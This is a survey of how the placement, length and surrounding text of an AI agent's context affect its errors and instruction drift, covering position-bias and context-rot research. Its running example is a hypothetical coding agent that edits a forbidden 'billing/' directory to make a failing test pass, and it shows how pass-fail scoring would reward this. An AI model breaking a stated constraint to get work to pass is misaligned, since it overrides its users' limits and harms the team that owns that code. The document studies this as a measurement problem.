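# How the Organization of Context Affects the Reliability of Long-Running AI Agents

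## What an agent's context contains and how errors and drift are measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. A long task can take hundreds of actions. For each one, the model can draw only on what it learned in training and on its context, which is the text containing its instructions, its past actions and their results, and any notes it has made.

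The same material can be arranged in an agent's context in many ways. An instruction can come at the beginning or the end. An old result can stay in full, be cut to a one-line summary, or be moved to a file that the agent opens when needed. Developers make these choices all the time, often to reduce cost, and the question is whether the choices by themselves change how often an agent errs and how far it departs from its instructions. There is some reason to expect that they do. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on managing long agent histories, cites several earlier studies in which accuracy fell as the context grew, even though the model still had all the information it needed.

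### The agent loop

Suppose a coding agent has to update an online shop's software to use the new version of a library. The only thing its instructions forbid is changing anything in the `billing/` directory, because another team maintains that code.

The model runs inside an ordinary program, the harness (many authors say "scaffold"), which assembles the context, runs the tools and manages the history. At the first step, the harness sends the model the user's request, descriptions of the tools, and a system prompt containing the standing instructions, including the ban on `billing/`. The model reads all this and writes a few lines of reasoning and a command, such as a search for every call to the old library. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends the command and its output (a tool result) to the context, and sends the whole text back. The model now reads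 that the calls are in 43 files and writes a command to open the first. The loop ends when the model reports that the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps or tokens.

Legrand, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mimosa Framework*, a paper on agents for scientific research, write the context at step k as

cₖ = [p, s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, sₖ]

where p is the prompt, sᵢ the model's output at step i, aᵢ the action that the harness extracts from that output, and rᵢ the result. In this basic form nothing ever leaves the list, so the context grows in proportion to the number of steps. The model keeps nothing of its own from one call to the next, which makes the list its whole memory of the task.

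Two harnesses can build quite different contexts from the same events, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests each new model on a small set of development tasks and picks a suitable harness before the main measurement, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Models take in text as tokens, short chunks of characters that in English average about three quarters of a word. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at one time. Suppose the shop agent starts with 3,000 tokens of system prompt and tool descriptions and a 500-token request, and each step adds 300 tokens of the model's own writing and 1,200 tokens of tool results. These figures are illustrative, and a single large file or test log can be many times larger.

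| Tokens in the context | After 5 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| User's request | 500 | 500 |
| Model's reasoning and commands | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| Tool results | 6,000 | 600,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 753,500 |

After 5 steps, the system prompt makes up 27% of what the model reads. The rest is the request, a search result and a few opened files. After 500 steps, the system prompt makes up 0.4%, and the ban on `billing/`, unchanged and still near the top, is some 750,000 tokens before the model's next command. The text in between includes old versions of files the agent has since edited, test failures it has since fixed, plans it gave up, and probably many mentions of `billing/` in search results and error messages. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the history would no longer fit after about 131 steps, and the harness would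 have to drop, shorten or move some of it.

The position and amount of text in the context might affect a model's output because of attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. For the token at position i, an attention layer computes a query vector qᵢ, and for every token j up to that point, a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The product qᵢ·kⱼ, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension, gives a score. The layer turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors. The product itself does not depend on the tokens' positions, so models need some way to encode position. A common method, rotary encoding, rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so that the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens. The same sentence can thus receive a different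 weight in a different place. Because the weights sum to 1, each added token also reduces the share left for the others, which Legrand and colleagues call dilution. How much harm this does has to be measured, since a model can learn to score the relevant tokens so high that thousands of irrelevant ones receive almost no weight.

### What a designer can rearrange

A designer can change four things about how information is presented to an agent while keeping the information the same. The first is its position. The ban on `billing/` can appear in the system prompt, or the harness can repeat it just before each new step. The second is the surrounding text. The ban can have its own paragraph, or it can sit among thirty other rules and a log full of paths that begin with `billing/`. The third is its form. A rule can be written as a sentence or a checklist item, and the first hundred steps can be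 kept as a full transcript or a summary. The fourth is whether the material is in the window or in a file or database that the agent has to consult. Handing part of the work to sub-agents is a variant of the fourth, since, as Chen and colleagues note, each sub-agent returns a shorter result and its own long history never enters the main context.

These changes rarely leave the information exactly as it was. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version, discards some information by design. An outside store can keep every word, but something has to decide what to fetch and when, and the agent gets no benefit from a note it never opens. When one arrangement outperforms another, the model may have used the same facts better, or it may simply have had more of the right facts in its context.

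### Error per step, success on the task, and drift

Error per step is the share of steps at which the agent does something wrong, such as misreading a result or editing the wrong file. Researchers define steps and mistakes differently enough that rates from separate studies can seldom be compared directly. The hazard, which is the probability of an error at a given step if none of the same kind has occurred before, is often more useful because it shows whether the risk changes as the task goes on.

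Success on the whole task is a single pass-or-fail judgment of the final state. For the shop agent, success might mean that the software runs on the new library and passes all its tests. A program can usually check this, so the result is easy to collect, but it doesn't record how the agent got there. Suppose that at step 310 one test keeps failing because of code in `billing/`. An agent that fixes that code passes every test and scores a success, even though it has broken its one prohibition. If it instead follows its instructions by stopping and reporting the obstacle, it scores a failure.

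Tests sometimes reveal a violation too, but they can't be relied on to do so. In one real agent trace that Chen and colleagues examined, the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in a second. After a faulty summary of its history, the agent removed them everywhere, and the code broke.

Instruction drift is a growing departure from unchanged instructions over the course of a task. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance per step of touching the forbidden directory has not drifted, even though it will touch it at least once in about 10% of 100-step runs and about 63% of 1,000-step runs. Evidence of drift has to show that the chance of a violation per step rises as the history gets longer. It also has to account for when the agent is tempted. If the failing test that tempts the agent into `billing/` only appears late in the job, violations will cluster late even if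 the context has no effect. A fair experiment would present the same temptation early in some runs and late in others.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Legrand and colleagues use "semantic drift" for an agent's gradual shift from completing its task towards staying consistent with its own earlier output. They connect this with what others call goal drift, a departure from the original objective. An agent can keep its objective and still forget a constraint, which is an instruction about how to work or what not to do, as the shop agent does when it repairs `billing/`.

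### How small error rates compound

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of completing n steps without error is pⁿ. An agent with p = 0.999 completes about 67% of 400-step runs without error, compared with about 2% for an agent with p = 0.99. The two would be hard to tell apart on a 10-step test, where the figures are 99% and 90%. The chance of at least one error reaches 50% after about 690 steps for the better agent and 69 for the weaker one. Rearranging the context can therefore determine whether a long task is feasible, even if it changes the per-step error rate by less than one percentage point.

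Early measurements gave this picture some support. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents of the time seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

This calculation overestimates the risk of failure, though, because it treats every error as final. A coding agent that misspells a function name sees an error message at the next step and corrects the name. If e is the error rate per step and r is the share of errors that the agent repairs before they do damage, the chance of lasting damage at each step is e(1 − r). An agent that errs at 1% of its steps and repairs nine errors in ten has a lasting error rate of 0.1%. It gets through 400 steps undamaged about 67% of the time, as does an agent that errs at 0.1% of its steps and repairs nothing. This leaves out the extra steps that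 repairs take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which covers models up to OpenAI's o3, attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

The assumption that every step carries the same independent risk also fits the data poorly. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Much of the failure must therefore come from particular tasks that the model could not do, rather than from an accumulation of random slips.

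Some errors, however, cannot be repaired, and breaking a prohibition is often one of them. An agent can restore a file in `billing/`, but it cannot recall a duplicate customer payment that the altered code has already sent. The plain formula pⁿ is therefore more accurate for such constraints than for ordinary coding mistakes. The record of earlier mistakes in the context may also make further mistakes more likely, in which case even the plain formula is too optimistic.

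### How long the tasks are in late 2026

METR usually measures agents by their 50% time horizon. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the humans needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new suite of tasks. Some are far longer than those in the old suite, on which METR had considered any figure above 16 hours unreliable. Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finishes tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the leading models can complete doubles roughly every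 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's main figure usually is, about half the attempts at such tasks still fail. The error bars are also wide. For the older suite, METR (2026) reported that the uncertainty was often a factor of two in either direction.

Results on everyday work are lower. OpenAI wrote in September that its system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). For tasks that its researchers hand over and then leave alone, the company estimated success rates for October of 46% on work that would take a human two to four hours and 35% on work that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Some of that increase may have come from researchers learning what to delegate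 rather than from better models. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

Some of this gap exists because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, but judgment probably accounts for more of it. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Arranging the context better may do little to prevent such failures.

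The hours in these figures measure how long a person would need, so they don't translate directly into steps or tokens. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs to have that knowledge in its context or in a store that it consults.

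## Where a fact sits in the context window

A model can fail to use a fact that is in its context, and the fact's position may be part of the reason. Position bias is a change in performance caused only by the location of information. Its best-known form is the "lost in the middle" effect, in which a model uses information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in between. Liu, Lin and colleagues named the effect in *Lost in the Middle* (2023; journal version 2024). That paper and most later work studied question answering and retrieval, not agents.

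### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues gave each model a question and 10, 20 or 30 passages from Wikipedia, each at most 100 tokens long. The 2,655 questions came from real Google searches. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others were distractors, meaning text that resembles the needed information but does not answer the question. A search system had picked them as the most relevant to the question. To test the effect of position, the researchers moved the answer passage within the list and changed nothing else. They counted a response as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

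Accuracy plotted against the answer's position formed a U. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell by more than 20% when the answer moved from the best position to the worst. The model answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the passage containing the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in a bad position, it scored lower than it did with none. A larger context window didn't help, since the 4,000-token and 16,000-token versions of the model had nearly identical curves on inputs that fit into both. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, scored higher overall, but its curve had the same shape.

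A second task used random identifiers instead of natural language. The model received a list of 75, 140 or 300 pairs of identifiers and had to return the partner of a given one. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every length. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the open model MPT-30B-Instruct did worst when the requested pair was in the middle of the list, and the lowest score in the experiment was 45.6%. When Liu and colleagues put the requested identifier before the list as well as after it, every model became nearly perfect, because it could then pick out the right pair as it read the list. The same change improved results on the Wikipedia questions very little.

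The researchers also tested other explanations. The U-shape remained when they used random passages as distractors, and when they shuffled the passages and told the model they had done so. It also appeared in MPT-30B before any instruction training, so instruction training can't be the only cause. Model size had a larger effect. Among Meta's Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version did better only when the relevant text was near the end, while the 13-billion and 70-billion versions did better when it was near either end. The 13-billion version had a 20-point gap between its best and worst positions, which further training cut to 10.

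### Why the middle gets less weight

Part of the explanation lies in how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes information between tokens. In most language models, a restriction called the causal mask limits each token's attention to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose an input has four tokens, and each one attends equally to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, the vector at position 1 is entirely token 1, the vector at position 2 is half token 1, the vector at position 3 is a third token 1, and the vector at position 4 is an equal mixture of all four tokens. At position 4, the second layer averages these four vectors, so token 1's share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4, or 52%. Token 4 is present only in the last of the four vectors, so its share is 1/4 × 1/4, or 6%.

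| Share of each token in the final vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers, attention only | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers, half attention and half residual | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of attention layers, with mild limits on the size of its weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, whatever the text is about. The proof depends on attention weights always being positive, so every early token keeps a path to every later one, and each layer adds more such paths.

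Position encoding works in the opposite direction, because many encodings lower the attention score as the distance between two tokens grows. Wu and colleagues analyzed a simple encoding that subtracts a fixed amount m from the score for each token of distance. After t layers, the greatest weight falls on tokens about t/(eᵐ − 1) positions back. For m = 0.1 and 24 layers, that is about 228 tokens before the current one, and doubling the number of layers doubles the distance. Rotary encoding has a similar but much weaker effect.

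Residual connections also increase the influence of recent tokens. Each transformer layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing the input, so the content of the last token has a direct route through the whole network. The bottom row of the table gives this route and the attention route equal weight. The values in that row already form a lopsided U with only four tokens and two layers.

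In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combined the three forces to predict how much influence each input token has, then compared the prediction with ten trained models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. For every layer, they measured how much of the result came from attention and how much from the residual route. They measured a token's actual influence mainly by calculating how strongly a small change in it would alter the probability of the model's predicted next token. On a scale where 1 would mean predicting all the influence at the wrong end of the text, the average error was 0.62 when the prediction included only attention and 0.09 when it included both attention and the residual route in their measured proportions. Most of the inputs were only 256 tokens long, with some checks at 2,048.

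The U-shape appears even in untrained networks. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how influence spreads through a deep network with random weights and found a peak at the start, an isolated spike at the last token and a deep trough between them. Measurements on an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers, closely matched the calculation. The trained version kept the overall shape, and the ratio between its highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury also found that switching rotary encoding off in the untrained network changed almost nothing, and concludes that efforts to flatten position encodings treat only a symptom. That conclusion seems too strong for trained models. With random weights, queries and keys carry no information, so rotating them can't matter on average, but training gives them content that rotation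 does affect.

Influence differs from accuracy, and neither Herasimchyk and colleagues nor Chowdhury claims to explain why a model gives wrong answers. Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, provide part of the link between the two. When they gave models a list of documents or worked examples, the first and last items received more attention than those between. They then estimated each model's preferred positions from a small sample and moved the most important items there. This improved answers on two kinds of task across ten models, without retraining.

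An item in the middle of a list therefore seems to be at a disadvantage, even if the list itself isn't in the middle of the context. If this carries over to agents, they could be more likely to miss a crucial line halfway down a long search result, even when that result is the newest thing in the context. A harness could reorder the lines, but only if something had already judged which ones were crucial.

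### How much depends on training

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a different paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, offer a competing account in which models learn the U-shape from training text. They argue that some of this text requires recall from anywhere in the input, and some mostly requires recall of what came last. To test this, they trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 items. In one task the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, and in another it had to repeat only the last one to seven items.

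Models trained only on the first task recalled nearly everything, usually starting from the beginning of the list, while those trained only on the second did best near the end. When the researchers combined the tasks, two sizes of GPT-2 produced the U-shape. Llama 3.2 1B, a newer design, remained nearly flawless at every position, although it now began recalling from both ends of the list.

Architecture still matters in this account. When repeating the whole list, a recurrent network, which also reads strictly from left to right, showed the same advantage for early items, but T5, whose encoder can look in both directions, did not. Liu and colleagues found something similar in 2023 with Flan-UL2, which also has a two-way encoder. Its accuracy varied by only 1.9 points across positions when the input was no longer than its training texts, but showed the U-shape on longer inputs.

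Wu and colleagues also have evidence that the training data matters. They trained small attention networks to find the right label among eight labelled items. When the relevant item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training examples, the networks did better with early items, and this advantage grew with more layers. Performance was U-shaped under only one of the training patterns they tried, in which the relevant item was always either first or last.

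So the architecture probably biases a model toward certain positions in the context, and the training data determine how much that bias affects its answers. Further training can reduce the bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) tracks Hunyuan-A13B, a Chinese open model, through additional training on long texts. The researchers hid a fact in inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a low probability to the correct answer. Perplexity was at first especially high for facts between 30% and 80% of the way through the input, but it fell substantially with further training. Results from 2023 are therefore a poor guide to models whose developers have since trained them on much longer inputs.

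### What happens as the window fills

Later studies disagreed about whether the effect existed. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the results differed because the studies filled different shares of the context window. A 6,000-token input fills most of an 8,000-token window but less than 5% of a 128,000-token one. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, setting the length of each input as a share of the model's window, from 6% to 100%. They placed the relevant text at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, and used irrelevant text as padding.

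When the input filled up to about half the window, all six models showed the familiar U-shaped pattern, with higher accuracy for text at the beginning and end than in the middle. With longer inputs, accuracy for text at the beginning dropped to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy for text at the end held up. When the window was completely full, Llama-3-70B did best with text at the end, worse with the middle and worst with the beginning.

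This matters for agents because their contexts keep growing. The shop agent passes the halfway point of a 200,000-token window after about 64 steps. If it ran on one of these six models, and the pattern held for rules as well as facts, the ban on `billing/` at the top of its context would go from a good position to the worst one as the context filled. A harness that compacts the history well before the window is full would avoid some of this. Both assumptions are doubtful, though, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the relevant text consisted of short statements about, for example, who was younger than whom.

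### Moving a whole problem into the middle

Agents have to carry out tasks as well as look up facts. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied the position of the task itself, placing a grade-school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of the context. The rest of the context was filled with similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. Contexts were about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and each condition used 50 problems. The study tested nine models, all from Chinese developers, and the last four in the table are the newer releases.

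| Change in accuracy from end to middle, in percentage points | Solved problems, 8,000 tokens | Solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Unsolved problems, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −86 | −94 | −88 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −12 | −88 | −94 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −12 | −34 | −48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0 | −22 |
| Kimi k2.5 | +4 | −6 | −36 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −8 | −32 | −54 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | +2 | −50 |
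| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −2 | −4 | −18 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | +2 | −34 |

With 50 problems per condition, the margin of error can reach 14 points, so the small differences in the table mean little, but the large ones are hard to dismiss. MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems when they were placed at the end of a 64,000-token context and 8% of the same problems when they were placed in the middle. Three of the four newer models had no clear drop when the test problem was placed among solved problems, but all four lost between 18 and 54 points when it was placed among unsolved ones at that length.

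Position alone doesn't explain these numbers. When the filler was unrelated prose, four of the five older models showed little or no reliable drop, even at 64,000 tokens. Only Qwen 2.5-7B clearly got worse, by about 30 points. When the filler was other problems, 76% of the older models' wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% for a problem at the end. The models were apparently solving the wrong problem. Zhang and colleagues concede that, at least among unsolved problems, the effect might be better described as interference from distractors. A middle position seems to hurt performance most when the surrounding text resembles what the model needs.

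The researchers then repeated the problem at the end while leaving the original in the middle. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models to within 4 points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. A second copy in the middle did less. It raised Kimi k2.5 from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, but left Qwen at 4%. At 64,000 tokens, the researchers tried the copy at the end on four of the older models, with solved problems as filler:

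| Accuracy at 64,000 tokens | Problem in the middle | In the middle, with a copy at the end | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0% | 84% | 94% |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 8% | 96% | 96% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 56% | 78% | 90% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 92% | 96% | 98% |

Zhang and colleagues present the copy as a way to diagnose the failure, not as a practical fix. It makes the problem more recent, more frequent and more conspicuous at the same time, so the experiment can't show which of these changes helped. I think the same caution applies to agents, because the harness would have to identify which of several hundred earlier passages to repeat. It can identify a standing instruction in advance, so the placement of instructions is a more promising case.

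### Near-perfect retrieval, and what it leaves open

Zhang and colleagues also checked the main results tables that the developers of the four newer models publish. All four included coding and agent benchmarks, but none included any of seven well-known families of long-context tests. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, does give scores on an eight-needle long-context test called MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution).

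The test uses a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing. Eight of the requests are identical, such as requests for a poem about the sea, but each gets a different reply. These eight replies are called needles. At the end, the user asks for one of them by number, such as the third poem about the sea, and the model has to reproduce it. The score measures how closely the output matches the original. This is harder than finding one odd sentence in a long document, because the model has to keep track of the poems' order and tell the right one from seven similar ones.

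| Score on the eight-needle test | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

These inputs are around a hundred times as long as the sets of passages that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble with in 2023. The scores are averages over all positions, but they limit how large a position bias could be. A score of 100% rules one out. At 96.3%, the model would still score about 89% in the middle third of the conversation if the requested poems were spread evenly and every error fell there. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the longer range gives 21%, so that score could hide a severe weakness in the middle. OpenAI reports the best result at any reasoning setting, and its table has no scores on this test for the Claude and Gemini models it lists.

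"Lost in the middle" no longer describes GPT-6 Astra's retrieval on request well, but an agent often has to use information that nobody has requested. The final question in the eight-needle test identifies the earlier information that matters. When the shop agent meets the failing test at step 310, the latest text contains no question about rules, and everything nearby concerns how to make the test pass. To respect the ban on `billing/`, the model has to connect the edit it is about to write with a sentence from some 465,000 tokens earlier. If someone interrupted the agent to ask which directory was off limits, GPT-6 Astra would very likely answer correctly, but that would be weak evidence of what it would have done without the interruption.

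There is some evidence that models can find a fact and still fail to use it. Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a retrieval question about a fact that the reasoning required. In one pair, the retrieval question asked whether John's kitchen had a marble floor, which the text stated, and the reasoning question asked whether Ethan, who was in that kitchen, was in a room with a marble floor. When the six models answered the retrieval question correctly, they answered the reasoning question correctly in only 72% to 82% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When they got the retrieval question wrong, the figure was 35% to 52%. Successful retrieval also removed most of the effect of the fact's position on reasoning.

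GPT-6 Astra would presumably do much better on such simple inferences. But the models could tell from these questions that they had to make an inference, and an agent about to break a rule gets no such hint. The experiment that would detect drift, with the same temptation early in some runs and late in others, would also test whether an agent notices that a rule applies without a hint, as long as the context didn't repeat the rule or include a question about it.

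## How much other text surrounds a fact, and in what order

Models often do worse as their context grows, a decline that many researchers call context rot. The term covers at least four causes, and a growing context usually brings more than one of them at once. By step 310, the shop agent's context is longer than at the start. It also contains distractors, such as log lines about functions with names like the one the agent needs, and outdated values, such as old versions of edited files. Facts that the agent has to combine, such as a function's definition and the settings that control it, may be 300,000 tokens apart. The causes need different remedies, since deleting any old text reduces length, but fixing the problem of outdated values requires removing or marking the particular passages that contain them.

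### Length by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in maths, coding and general knowledge, split each into evidence and a question, and inserted filler between the two. To check that the model could still find the evidence, they separately asked it to copy out the problem word for word. With essays as filler bringing the total to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but solved them with 24.2% lower accuracy than without filler.

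Essays might distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell by 48 points. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points when the evidence was moved to the end, right before the question. In the last test, they masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it, but it still counted toward the position numbers. Llama's accuracy fell by 50 points on the additions and about 20 on the maths problems.

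Larger commercial models held up better. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet model on four tasks each, and adding 30,000 spaces changed eleven of the twelve scores by 7 points or less. The exception was Claude's score on multiple-choice questions, which fell by 68 points.

Spaces and masking can themselves lower accuracy. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026; not the Liu of the 2023 position experiments) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. At the greatest length, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time when the filler was visible random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence, but only around 50% of the time when the same filler was masked. Masking leaves a jump of thousands of positions between neighbouring tokens. Such jumps don't occur in training,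 which probably explains the drop. Whitespace is also unusual input, and about 4,000 tokens of it lowered the same model's score on general-knowledge questions from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

Liu's result covers looking up one fact, and the knowledge test with visible neutral text stopped at 4,000 tokens. Neither result rules out that length harms reasoning, which is what Du and colleagues mostly measured. Their results with essays don't depend on spaces or masks, although essays add content as well as length. It therefore seems likely that length harmed reasoning in small models of that period, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

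As a remedy, Du and colleagues also had the model recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recitation and the question. On maths problems in contexts of about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about long sets of documents. It gained about 2 points even when the documents totalled only 4,000 tokens, so some of the benefit may come from the extra step rather than the shorter prompt. An agent's harness could do the same before a difficult decision, but a model that overlooks the ban on `billing/` would also leave it out of the recitation.

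More recent models show little benefit from shortening alone. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) used BABILong, a test that scatters simple facts about people and objects through prose from old books. One shortening procedure cut the context to a quarter of its length by removing only the prose. The other removed the middle of the prompt, whatever it contained.

| Accuracy on BABILong | Full context | A quarter left, all facts kept | A quarter left, middle removed |
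|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% | 30.8% |

Removing only the prose helped the two weaker models and made no clear difference to the two stronger ones. Removing the middle hurt all four badly, because it deleted at least one fact in 99% of samples. On a second test, in which models trace connections through a list of about 68,000 tokens, removing only the irrelevant entries made no reliable difference to any model. A harness that shortens an agent's history without regard to relevance therefore risks far more than it can gain, at least with models like these and contexts of this size.

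Longer tasks can also be harder in themselves. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested coding agents built on nine models by having them restore programs, some of which needed many interdependent repairs. Tasks with more of these repairs produced longer contexts and lower scores, but scores also fell as the repairs increased among runs with contexts of similar length.

### Distractors

In *Context Rot*, a July 2025 report that popularized the term, Hong, Troynikov and Huber of Chroma, a company that builds retrieval tools, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In one experiment, they hid a sentence in a long text and asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, which was to write every week. They also added distractors, sentences that resembled the answer but gave a professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high-school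 classmate's advice, or advice the narrator no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the damage grew with the length of the text. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference in the basic version of this task.

Hong and colleagues also used 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. Allowing models to reason first raised scores on both versions, but a gap remained. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it did. The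 comparison is realistic, but it can't show how much of the gap came from the length of the history, the distractors in it, or the need to work out which parts mattered.

In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) varied the filler text while holding context length fixed, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens. They mixed "hard" distractors, Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that lacked the answer, with either random passages or a repeated filler sentence. Most of the drop in performance came from the first small share of hard distractors. In one setting with Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total drop occurred as hard distractors rose from none to 10% of the filler.

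The arithmetic of attention offers an explanation. Let p be the share of hard distractors in the filler. The attention left for the passage with the answer is then

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

where a is the weight of the filler, relative to the answer passage, if all of it were easy, b is its weight if all of it were hard, and c is the weight of everything else. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues measured a gap that makes b about 340 times a. With no hard distractors the filler's weight is a, with 10% it is about 35a, and with 100% it is 340a. The first tenth thus multiplies the competition by 35, and the other nine tenths multiply it by only 10 more.

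This suggests that removing half the distractors from a context will do little, and an experiment by Gao and colleagues with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B partly supports that. They started with 131,000 tokens and removed either hard distractors or random passages. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way. Removing hard distractors helped more only when almost none remained. The formula doesn't predict that removing random passages would help so much, and the result is hard to reconcile with Liu's conclusion that added length does little harm. The discrepancy may arise because real prose competes for attention in a way that random numbers do not.

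Liu's evidence on competition is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave a second code for the same river, and nothing in the prompt indicated which code to prefer. With one such statement, even a perfect reader could only guess between the two codes. Statements that used the same wording for other things reduced the five small models' accuracy very little in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) provides better evidence. It replaced the strongest competing passages with weaker ones while keeping the number of passages and the length nearly constant, and the models recovered some of the correct answers they had lost.

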